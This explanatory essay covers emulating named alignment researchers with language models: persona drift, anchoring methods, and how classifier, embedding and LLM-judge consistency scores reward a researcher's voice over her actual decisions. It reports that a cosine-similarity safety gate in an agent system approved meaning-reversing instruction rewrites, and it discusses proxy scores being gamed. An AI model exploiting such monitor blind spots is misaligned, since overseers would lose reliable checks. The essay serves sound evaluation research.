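# Tuning a simulated researcher's persona without rewarding mimicry

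## What anchoring is supposed to preserve in an emulated researcher

An emulation is a language model set up to answer and decide as one particular person would. The builder gives a model the person's corpus (their collected writing and recorded speech), either in the prompt or through further training, and instructs it to reply as that person. Developers already simulate customers, students and fictional characters in similar ways. Emulations of working scientists are newer, and much of the interest in them comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

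Over a long session, a model emulating a researcher tends to lose the persona it started with, which researchers call persona drift. Anchoring is any technique that holds an emulation to its persona during extended use. People usually tune an anchor's settings against an automatic measure of how much the output sounds in character. This is risky because an emulation can sound exactly like a researcher and still pick the wrong experiment.

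### Why copy a named researcher

The first reason is a shortage of people. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that working out how to build superintelligence safely is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work, that it may have to happen very fast, and that humans are slow and scarce. Ordinary AI agents could supply a lot of the labour. But labour may not be what is missing. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, puts the bottleneck at strategic judgement: turning a vague worry into a precise question, and deciding which directions matter at all. As execution gets cheap, Africa expects senior researchers with good taste to become more valuable. If so, the thing worth copying is the judgement of the few people who have it. (Africa also doubted, in March 2026, that AI would replace that judgement within 18 months, which is a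 reason to test an emulation hard before trusting it.)

The other reason is safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute warns that handing alignment work to AI agents in stages could produce catastrophically misleading safety assessments. Copying a trusted person looks like a way to stay close to human judgement. If the emulation does what that person would have done, its results should be no worse than theirs, and a thousand copies can be run. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares disagree about much else but agree that a fully faithful imitation of an alignment researcher should be safe.

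Calling an emulated researcher "fully faithful" assumes a lot. A language model predicts text that would plausibly come from the researcher, rather than running her mind. Its predictions are only useful on problems she hasn't already written about, where the corpus gives the least guidance. Predicting her view of an experiment proposed this week takes modest extrapolation, but predicting an essay she would publish in 2050 also requires guessing how the world will have changed, including whether AI systems will be writing the essays by then. The sensible use is therefore for near-term questions, with the real researcher available to check the answers occasionally.

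*Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a forum post, argues that a top model given someone's writings and a clever prompt starts to think like them, well enough to speed up alignment research enormously. One commenter often asks models to criticise drafts in the persona of Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. The commenter found that the models' criticism lacked the unusual insight he often supplies, and guessed that a better copy would need something like a thousand pages of his unedited thoughts.

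*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) gives the most candid account of a working self-replica. Alexey Turchin put the facts that best predict his behaviour into a prompt of about 300,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). He put another 800,000 tokens, mostly fifteen years of diaries, into a separate memory file. After about a month's work, he estimated that the replica got 70% of facts about his life right, that its "vibe", meaning style and personality, was 20% accurate, and that its capacity for brilliant new ideas was near zero. These are one man's estimates about himself, made with 2024 models, and the numbers will have changed since. Rating the three things separately is still useful because the scores differed so much.

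None of the three ratings, though, measures whether the replica chooses what Turchin would choose, which is what matters to someone who wants research judgement. Enthusiasts for emulating alignment researchers have suggested checking this by putting the same questions to the emulation and the researcher, measuring how far their answers differ, and having the researcher grade the emulation as a substitute on several dimensions.

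### How a persona wears off

Even an emulation that passes such a check at the start of a session may fail it three hours later. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own persona, talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterward, they went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question. A short program scored each reply from 0 to 1. For a persona told always to reply in French, the score was the estimated probability that the reply was in French.

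Averaged over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B (a Meta model from 2023) drifted significantly within those eight rounds and began to pick up its partner's persona. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text as it produces each new token. In a smaller model of the same family, the share of attention going to the persona instructions held steady within a turn and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This is a correlation, as they acknowledge, and the models are old, but newer models also drift.

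In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran seven newer models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds, in the roles of eight fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others were a series of ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one. Knowledge of the character, style and staying in role all declined, and they declined faster in the task dialogues. Larger models also declined, but less. Every dialogue fitted well within the model's context window, so the persona description never dropped out of it.

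The models' answers to a personality questionnaire also drifted away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the last round, the word patterns that distinguished persona text from plain model text had declined by 41%.

These two findings are a problem for an emulated researcher. Research sessions consist of tasks, and fidelity fell fastest during tasks. The failure is also hard to notice, because the model still gives coherent, competent answers under the researcher's name after it has reverted to the default assistant.

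Drift doesn't always lead to the default assistant persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants, where that default is the persona at risk. They gave 23 models the history of one long, real coding session and asked them questions about themselves. Compared with runs on meaningless filler of the same length, 17 models lost at least 0.3 points on a 0–3 scale of assistant-like manner. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences would say that it liked Python. The shift was often present at the earliest point measured, and histories from unrelated sessions caused about as much of it. Together, the two studies suggest that accumulated context displaces whatever persona was there before, and that the persona that replaces it depends on the context.

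These experiments all concern how models talk, what they know about a character and how they describe themselves. None followed a real person's choices, so we can't learn from them whether an emulation's decisions drift faster or slower than its style.

### Anchors, and the scores people tune them by

An operator can anchor an emulation in three main ways. The first is to re-insert the persona text during the conversation, choosing how often and how much of it to repeat. The second is to retrieve passages relevant to each question from the corpus and give them to the model, as *MirrorMind* (2025) does with the papers of individual scientists. The third is to steer the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to keep them near a chosen region. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this to hold models to their default assistant character. An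 anchor for a named researcher would need a direction for that researcher instead.

Re-insertion partly reduces persona drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four current models play a student with ADHD across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a 54-point scale. With no anchor, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the visible symptoms had disappeared by the end. Repeating the full persona text slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%, but no method stopped it.

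To compare anchors, Leins and colleagues needed a consistency score, an automatic measure of how in-character an output seems. Three kinds of score are common.

- An in-character classifier learns to tell the person's text, or text that fits the persona, from other text; the authorship-verification methods that Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, apply to simulated users are close relatives.
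- Embedding similarity turns the output and the corpus into numerical vectors and measures how close they lie, though *SPASM* (2026) uses a variant that compares a model's later answers with its own first ones.
- A language-model judge reads the output and grades its fidelity to the persona, which is how Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored most of their dialogues.

Any of these measures is reasonable to look at, but maximising one runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. A school judged only by exam results will get better at exams, but its pupils may or may not know more. Likewise, someone who tries fifty anchor settings and keeps the one with the highest persona score has found a setting that scores well, but it may or may not preserve what the score was meant to measure.

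In the study by Leins and colleagues, one anchor slowed the decline by 87%, far more than any other. A monitoring model received the judges' ratings on eighteen behaviours, identified which had slipped, and wrote the student a short corrective instruction. The experimenters then measured success with the same eighteen ratings. This makes it hard to tell whether the whole persona held together better or only the rated behaviours did. An anchor built around those ratings would do well on them either way, so it would take an outside measure to find out what happened to everything else.

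### Answer A and answer B

A hypothetical alignment researcher has money for one experiment. She has built a lie detector for language models, a small program that reads a model's internal activations and flags statements the model represents as false. She could run the detector on a much larger model, or she could stay with the current model and check whether the detector responds to lying or only to the hesitant wording that tends to come with it. She would fund the check, because throughout her career she has tried to disprove a result before scaling it up.

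A colleague puts the question to two versions of her emulation, tuned differently.

Answer A sounds unmistakably like the researcher. It opens with her usual "suppose I'm wrong about this", makes a dry joke about benchmarks, cites an essay she wrote years ago, and then recommends the larger model.

Answer B is two flat sentences that any assistant could have written. Its advice is to fund the check, because if the detector responds to wording, you will learn nothing from the larger run.

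Answer A is "wrong" only in the sense that she would not have chosen it. She might be mistaken about the check, and if so, a faithful emulation would repeat her mistake. A user who wants the best available answer, no matter whose it is, doesn't need a persona.

It matters whose judgement is being emulated, because good researchers disagree. In August 2026, Anthropic tested models on choosing between AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model picked the proposal that the experts preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The estimate for human researchers was 77%, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. So "what a good researcher would fund" often has no single answer, and a default assistant is a poor guide to it. If an emulation slides back to its default, the colleague no longer gets the judgement of the particular researcher they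 wanted to consult.

Answer A is mimicry because it reproduces how the person sounds but not how she decides. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes the same distinction for simulated shoppers, between communicative fidelity (matching people's style, length and politeness) and decision fidelity (matching what they then do). It also warns that a simulator can get the overall mix of decisions right while assigning them to the wrong people. An emulated researcher could likewise approve the right number of experiments but choose the wrong ones.

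The discussion between Karnofsky and Soares includes a guess at how answers like A come about. They imagine an AI imitating a researcher called Alice that runs out of familiar patterns just when the work gets difficult. It can't take the step she would take, so it makes moves that are "locally or superficially Alice-like". For example, after decoding every neuron in a network, Alice stops to rethink her whole approach, while the imitation goes back and decodes the first neuron again.

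The colleague deciding where the money goes needs answer B. Its flat style is easy to fix, since any decent model could rewrite those two sentences in her voice without changing the recommendation. Restyling would not fix answer A, and its style may even do harm, because a colleague who knows her well will recognize her voice and become less careful.

Voice matters for some jobs. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern wants a model that emulates one user's values and preferences, and complains that in mid-2026 chatbots still imitate him badly despite his enormous corpus. He can hardly bear to read their style, and says he could not publish such text under his name without betraying his readers. Anyone who wants drafts to publish under their own name, or wants to rehearse how a particular critic will phrase an objection, needs the model to reproduce the person's voice as well as their decisions.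 Voice can also help detect drift. If the researcher's turns of phrase vanish two hours into a session, the default assistant has probably come back and the decisions should be checked, though they need checking even when the phrasing persists.

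## Classifiers and embedding similarity: what they measure and what they miss

Two common consistency scores, in-character classifiers and embedding similarity, work without a language-model judge. Both take little enough compute to run on every reply, which makes them attractive for comparing, say, fifty anchor settings. Neither was designed to detect a wrong decision, and it is quite hard to make them do so.

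### Training a classifier

Suppose an engineer wants a classifier for the researcher with the lie detector. The engineer cuts her corpus into passages and labels each one 1. These are the positive examples. Passages by other writers get the label 0 and serve as negative examples. A program then turns every passage into a list of numbers, x. In the simplest version, the numbers record how often each word and short run of letters occurs, with less weight on those that occur in every text (a scheme called TF-IDF). Training looks for weights, w, and a constant, b, that bring

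p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

close to 1 for her passages and close to 0 for the others. The term w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A phrase she uses constantly, such as "suppose I'm wrong about this", gets a positive weight and pushes p up.

The engineer checks the classifier on passages kept out of training, then runs the emulation's replies through it. The score is either the average p or the share of replies with p above 0.5.

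A score of p = 0.97 means that the emulation's text, which belongs to neither labelled group, looks much more like the texts labelled 1 than those labelled 0. It doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that she would have said this.

Simple classifiers that count words and letters can identify personas surprisingly well. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), one such classifier identified which of 43 assigned personas a model was playing with 32.6% accuracy, compared with 2.3% for guessing.

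Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, built classifiers for real appeal judges, school board members and district councillors, using speech from recorded video meetings. They trained a separate classifier for each speaker, with the other speakers as negatives. Their "classifier fool rate" is the share of a simulated speaker's utterances that the classifier accepts as real. Because a bland remark could come from almost anyone, they also trained a classifier to pick the speaker from the whole group.

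Fine-tuning three models on the transcripts raised the fool rate from 0.26–0.38 to 0.51–0.58. The share of utterances that the second classifier attributed to the right speaker rose only from 0.15–0.20 to 0.23–0.31. The simulated officials therefore gained more in plausibility than in what distinguishes one official from another. Merrill and Srivastava also excluded speakers from the main results if their classifiers did badly on their real utterances. A classifier built for a researcher should pass the same check before it is used to score an emulation.

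### The negatives decide what the classifier learns

A classifier learns whichever features most easily separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Replies from a default assistant are the obvious choice for negative examples, since an emulation often drifts towards that voice, but they are also very easy to distinguish from a human's writing.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) trained classifiers to sort product reviews into seven groups, one human and six for different language models. The classifiers recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the most useful features. Several contractions appear twice in the list of top features, probably because the program counted versions with straight and curly apostrophes as different words.

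When the negatives are assistant text, the classifier can identify the researcher's writing from catchphrases, sentence rhythm and perhaps the shape of an apostrophe. Nothing in training teaches it to detect which experiment a passage recommends. Answer A, which has the researcher's voice but the wrong recommendation, would therefore score very well, and answer B would fail.

The engineer could instead use other researchers' writing as negatives, but if the target researcher writes about lie detectors and the others write about chip exports, a classifier can identify her by the word "activations" alone. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) raises the same problem for programmers, where a model trained with negatives from unrelated parts of a codebase may learn to distinguish the parts rather than the authors.

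Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much this matters. They used English Bible translations, because the same passage exists in several styles. Their overlap parameter is

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once you know which passage it is. At α = 0 each translation contributes different passages, so content alone identifies the translation. At α = 1 they all contribute the same passages, and only style can.

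With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9% on test data of the same kind, but 55.3%, barely above chance, on test data where both translations covered the same passages. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 86% and 89% on every test set. The α = 0 classifier had mostly learned content, yet it would have scored higher on an ordinary held-out test.

Matching the content is therefore the right way to measure voice, but it makes the classifier worse at everything else. Liu and colleagues tried to use the classifier's internal numbers to identify the passage it had just read, and succeeded more than 70% of the time at α = 0 but less than 10% at α = 1. Training had removed most of the information about the text's content, which includes any recommendation the text makes.

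To make a classifier sensitive to the researcher's decisions, the engineer would need negative examples written in her voice, on her topics, that reach conclusions she rejects. She hasn't written any, and if a language model produced them by reversing her arguments, the classifier might learn to detect the model's edits instead. The engineer would also have to know the researcher's conclusion on each question, and it would be simpler to compare that conclusion directly with the emulation's.

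The reverse case, the same decision in many voices, is easy to produce. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small models to adopt eleven personas and asked them where to buy steroids. In the printed replies, every persona refused, though the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone. A classifier could match every reply to its persona, but its accuracy would be no evidence of what the models would do, since they all refused.

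### From text to a cosine

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, trained so that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. To score an emulation, an operator embeds every passage in the corpus, averages the vectors into one vector c, embeds the reply as r, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(r, c) = (r · c) / (‖r‖ ‖c‖)

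The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Some studies report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the cosine.

In a toy case, each vector has three numbers. The corpus has two passages, (4, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 1), which average to (3, 3, 1). Answer A is (3, 2, 1) and answer B is (1, 2, 3).

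| Text | Vector | r · c | ‖r‖ × ‖c‖ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (3, 2, 1) | 16 | 16.31 | 0.98 |
| Answer B | (1, 2, 3) | 12 | 16.31 | 0.74 |
| Answer A with its recommendation reversed | (3, 2, 1.2) | 16.2 | 16.56 | 0.98 |

The last row keeps the joke, the old essay and the catchphrase, and changes only which experiment gets funded. The numbers are invented, and the small shift in that row is an assumption about how real embeddings behave.

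Averaging is a problem even if the embedding is perfect. The vector c represents a whole career as a single point, so it holds almost nothing about the choice she faces this week. It can even be misleading. If she has spent years criticising the rush to larger models, her corpus mentions them often, and a reply in favour of a larger model may be closer to the average than a reply against it.

Similarity scores also depend on what the embedding model learned to ignore. General-purpose embeddings mostly track topic, while authorship embeddings are trained to place texts by one writer close together whatever they are about. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a common training method, due to Wegmann and colleagues. Each training example contains two texts by the same author from different conversations, and a third text by someone else from the same conversation as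 one of them. Training pulls the first two together and pushes the third away, so shared subject matter no longer helps identify the author.

*AuthorMix* (2026) follows this method with books from Project Gutenberg. Its encoder reached an AUC of 0.72 on authors it had not seen. AUC is the chance that a random same-author pair scores as more alike than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The separation of style from content is rarely complete, and *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) notes that some topic information still leaks through when one encoder handles both.

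An authorship embedding measures an emulation's voice more cleanly than a general embedding does. It should also give the operator less information about the emulation's recommendation, because it was trained to ignore content.

### Negation and opposed conclusions

General-purpose embeddings keep some content, but they often fail to separate a conclusion from its opposite. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them, so that the two contradict each other, raises the similarity to 0.98.

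*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports the most thorough test, an audit of a safety check in a working AI-agent system. The check compared each rewritten instruction with the original and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarms for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

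A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and almost 1, while faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The scores did worst on changed quantities and on "must" softened to "should", and better on negation. This is a problem for anyone emulating a researcher, because her decisions are often about how many samples to collect or whether a check is essential or optional.

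Part of the problem is how people write, since reversing an instruction takes one word, while agreeing with it in different words changes nearly all of them. Frias therefore built pairs matched for word overlap and tested nine encoder configurations on them. All nine detected differences in wording almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.975, but their AUCs for detecting differences in the decision ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

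The two strongest encoders did better on the plainest contrast, a full reversal against a paraphrase with equal word overlap, and reached 0.79–0.90. So embeddings can represent negation. But when Frias put one of those two encoders into the deployed check, it still did no better than chance on new text. The tests were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

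Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, found the same weakness in a different task, retrieving arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three embedding models they tried, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Fine-tuning on opposed arguments cut this to 2%. On another test set, though, fine-tuning raised the share of arguments that took the right side but were about the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%, so the improvement on stance came partly at the expense of topic.

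A stance-aware encoder could probably tell answers A and B apart if it had something like the researcher's own reply to the same question to compare them with. The corpus average doesn't provide a stance to match, so answer A is likely to score higher against it because it uses her words. An operator who has her reply can see which experiment she chose and hardly needs the cosine similarity.

### Passing for the author

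If these scores mainly measure voice, it helps to know how well current models imitate a voice. The strictest tests of this come from authorship verification, the forensic task of deciding whether two texts have the same author.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 ordinary writers from four genres. Each model was given five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer, and was asked to write that text in the writer's style. Verification models then judged whether the imitation and the original had the same author. As a baseline, four of the models wrote from the summary alone.

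| Genre | Judged same author, five samples | Judged same author, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Online forums | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The right column changes how the other should be read. On news, a model that had never seen the journalist's writing passed as the journalist 93% of the time. It can't have been copying the journalist's style, so sharing content with the original was apparently enough. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a separate test of identifying a text's author, and attributed it to overlap in topic.

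Giving the models more samples, up to ten, made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target made the imitations harder to attribute to the true author. For email, the share with the true author among the top five guesses fell from 69% to 36%. An anchor that retrieves relevant passages also chooses them largely by topic. An operator tuning it by this score would have a reason to retrieve random passages instead, even though passages on the topic are the most likely to contain the person's view.

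In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) kept the content fixed by having GPT-4o rewrite one source text per genre (emails, text messages and tweets) in the style of each target author. They tried four prompting methods, from a single sentence to a procedure that drafts several plans and votes on them. Six verification methods rejected most of the rewritten texts, and no prompting method was reliably better than the others.

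Some verifiers rejected the imitations more often than they rejected real text by other people. For one of them, LUAR, the rate of correct rejections on email was 69% higher for the imitations in relative terms. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers, and they suspect that these verifiers were partly detecting machine writing. If so, a low score for an emulation may only confirm that a machine wrote the text, which the operator already knew.

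GPT-4o is an old model. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026 on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because each reviewer's style hardly varied. Each model was given three reviews by the same person and wrote one in that person's style about a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its cosine distance from the reviewer's own texts was below 0.26 in LUAR's embedding. Two reviews by one person are typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37.

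The pass rate was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for the other three models. On average, every model except Gemini was further from its target than another human reviewer would be.

However, Gemini had an advantage because it copied from the samples. Its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, and 690 even when the prompt forbade copying. The human writers repeated only 58 sentences between their own reviews. An emulation that scores well by copying may also repeat old conclusions.

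These simple attacks only put a few samples in a prompt. Gupta and Ishihara also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more strategic attacks with open models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. People are easier to fool than software. When Merrill and Srivastava showed crowdworkers a real and a simulated meeting excerpt side by side, they picked the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

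A voice is hard to copy completely, though a determined attacker can get close. We can learn little about an emulation's quality from a failed authorship check, or about its choices from a passed one. Wang and colleagues gave the models a summary, and Zeng and Nini gave them a source text, so the models had no conclusions of their own to reach. Gupta and Ishihara let the models form an opinion of the product but had no record of what the reviewer would have thought of it.

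Merrill and Srivastava did look at decisions, but only at whether each simulated official voted in line with what it had just argued. Fine-tuning raised the fool rate for every model but did not consistently improve the agreement between votes and arguments. They call for stronger decision-level validation.

### Counting style features openly

A classifier's score doesn't show which habit is missing. Konnelly and colleagues avoid this by defining style as the rates of specific features. Their personas are eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a busy multitasker. Each persona has a target of none, low, medium or high for eight features, including questions, hedges, filler words and capital letters. They then use simple rules and word lists to count these features in the simulated customer's messages.

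The adherence score is Kendall's tau, calculated for each feature over every pair of personas. A pair is in the right order if the persona with the higher target also shows the higher rate. The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 with an allowance for ties. A second score, an AUC, measures how well personas can be told apart by comparing short runs of letters across conversations.

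Konnelly and colleagues compared personas written as rates with personas written as adjectives and example phrases, over about 4,100 customer-service conversations. With rates, adherence rose from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5-mini, but stayed at 0.02 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the gain came from a list of rules against behaving like an assistant. Without those rules, GPT-5-mini did worse, though still much better than with adjectives.

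An operator could adapt this to a real researcher by counting her questions, hedges and contractions per thousand words and comparing the emulation's rates with hers. The comparison would show which rates had drifted. It would work less well for someone with a plain style. The test based on runs of letters did no better than chance on personas defined mainly by the absence of markers, such as the busy multitasker.

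Text can also match a style specification without sounding natural, as Konnelly and colleagues stress. Their models met the target for politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!" and the target for filler by putting "um" at the start of a sentence. They also note that their scores don't measure semantic appropriateness, so an emulation could hedge exactly as often as the researcher does, but about the wrong claims.

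## Judges who decide whether an answer is in character

Classifiers and embeddings mostly ignore what a reply recommends. A language-model judge can assess the recommendation because it processes the whole reply and takes instructions in plain English. For example, an operator can ask it whether the researcher would fund a particular experiment. It will nearly always answer, but it can only use the information in its prompt and what it learned about her in training.

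### What the judge gets

A judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt. It begins with the task, which is to rate how well a reply fits the speaker's profile and the conversation. Five slots follow, which an operator might fill in like this for the researcher with the lie detector.

| Slot | Content |
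|---|---|
| Persona description | An alignment researcher, blunt and dry, who often says "suppose I'm wrong about this" and tries to disprove a result before scaling it up |
| Context | A colleague has money for one experiment and asks whether to run the detector on a larger model or check what it responds to |
| Reply | The full text of answer A |
| Rubric | From 1 (clearly inconsistent with the profile) through 3 (mixed or uncertain) to 5 (clearly consistent) |
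| Output | One whole number from 1 to 5 |

To score an anchor setting, the operator averages these numbers over many replies. Some operators ask the judge to choose between two replies instead.

A careful judge might mark answer A down because the description mentions the researcher's habit of trying to disprove results. But if the emulation had presented the larger run as an attempt to break the detector, the description would fit either experiment. The researcher would still fund the check, though that information isn't in the prompt.

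The score also depends on choices unrelated to the persona. Li, Wei and colleagues found that judges' accuracy changed noticeably when a seven-point scale replaced the five-point one. It also varied with the judge model and its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Anyone comparing anchors should keep all three fixed.

### Three consistency scores

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the single grade with many yes-or-no comparisons. They simulated chat partners, students and therapy patients, and used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. In their notation, J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds text y consistent with reference x, and 0 if not. P is the persona description, rₜ is the simulated person's t-th line, and T is the number of lines.

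Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description:

(1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that fit everything the simulated person said earlier:

(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), with t running from 2 to T and i over all earlier lines

Because of the minimum, a clash with any one earlier line is enough to give a line 0.

Question-and-answer consistency uses K questions about the persona, such as how a socially anxious patient feels about crowds. For each question k, the judge compares the answer in the description, aₖ, with the answer that the conversation implies by line t, âₜₖ:

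(1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

Suppose an emulation of the researcher gives four replies. It favours checking the detector in the first three and recommends the larger model in the fourth. If the judge fails only the fourth, prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75. Line-to-line consistency is 2/3, or 0.67, because only reply 4 of the three later replies does not fit what came before. Two questions, about her sense of humour and what she does before scaling up, give eight comparisons. If only the last comparison about scaling fails, the score is 7/8, or 0.88.

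Now suppose the emulation recommends the larger model from the start and always defends the choice as a way of testing the detector. Its line-to-line consistency rises to 1 because it never contradicts itself, even though its recommendation is wrong every time. The other two scores may also reach 1 if the judge accepts the defence.

To validate the scores, Abdulhai and colleagues asked thirty people to rate snippets of dialogue from 1 to 6, and counted ratings of 4 or more as "consistent". The last three columns of the table show how often the judge agreed with these raters.

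| Score | What the judge compares | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | Each line with the persona description | 74.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| Line-to-line | Each line with all earlier lines | 94.3% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Question-and-answer | Answers implied by the conversation with answers from the description | 49.6% | 71.9% | 78.2% |

On average, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time. (The paper's text gives 77% and 69%, but the judge's figure is higher either way.) This is weaker support for the judge than it sounds, because people who agree only 73% of the time on a two-way choice don't share a firm idea of consistency for the judge to match.

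Some of the individual figures also need careful interpretation. On question-and-answer consistency for chat partners, the judge agreed with people about as often as random guessing would. The 94.3% agreement on line-to-line consistency is probably high largely because chat partners rarely contradicted themselves. All three models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested scored at least 0.90 on this measure, so a judge that passed every line would also have scored well.

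A low score doesn't always mean a worse simulation. As a chat partner, Llama-8B scored 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency and Mistral-7B scored 0.96, yet Abdulhai and colleagues found Llama's text more complex. Bland text contains less that could contradict anything. Abdulhai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores may penalise justified changes of mind. A good researcher who drops a plan after bad results would lose points for contradicting herself.

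All three scores compare the output with a description or with the simulator's own earlier words. None compares it with a real person's choice, which was impossible here because the personas were synthetic. GPT-4o-mini wrote the patients' conditions, for example. The missing comparison became more serious when Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency as a training reward.

Newer judges agree with people more closely. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), two annotators and GPT-5.1 rated role-play answers to 200 queries. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.82 and 0.84, and the two annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a judge's ratings of how well responses embodied their persona correlated with those of each of three annotators at 0.87 to 0.91. An operator can therefore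 use a current model in place of a human rater to assess the visible signs of a persona. But the human raters also worked from persona descriptions, so a judge that agrees with them perfectly will share any mistakes those descriptions cause.

### Telling one speaker from another

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge should pass the more basic test of identifying who is speaking before anyone trusts its grades.

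Each test item is a two-line exchange from a novel, a screenplay or a video in which an expert explains a subject to people of different ages. Only the first speaker is named. The judge receives profiles of four candidates for the second speaker (five for the videos) and divides its confidence among them. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates have profiles that resemble the right one's.

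Most models got 40–60% of the items right. The best, a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8%. Twenty students, half of them doing PhDs, averaged 90.8% on a sample.

In one failure especially relevant to emulated researchers, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to the style of a line than to direct evidence of who was speaking. In a scene from a Harry Potter novel, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is. The other speaker then tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. That speaker must be Ron, but the model put 75% on Hermione and 10% on Ron because the tone seemed too measured for him.

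A judge that would attribute Ron's real words to Hermione will probably also mark them as out of character for Ron. It might likewise reject something the researcher really wrote because she was less dry than usual that day. It would treat Answer B the same way because its style is flat, even though its recommendation is correct.

A grader is told whose line it is grading, so it never has to choose among four similar people. Even so, a high grade carries little information if the grader would have given the same grade to a similar colleague's answer. An operator who wants this researcher's judgement, rather than that of a typical sceptical alignment researcher, needs a judge that can tell the two apart.

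The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because the two percentages come from different sets of items, each chosen to be hard for a model. Zhou and colleagues began with over 110,000 items and kept 28,565 after removing very short lines and items on which the model Qwen-max gave the right speaker a probability above 50%. The students saw only items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had got confidently wrong. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary dialogue, which isn't selected this way. The models tested date from 2025, and the strongest nearly always had the right speaker in their top two, so current models probably do better.

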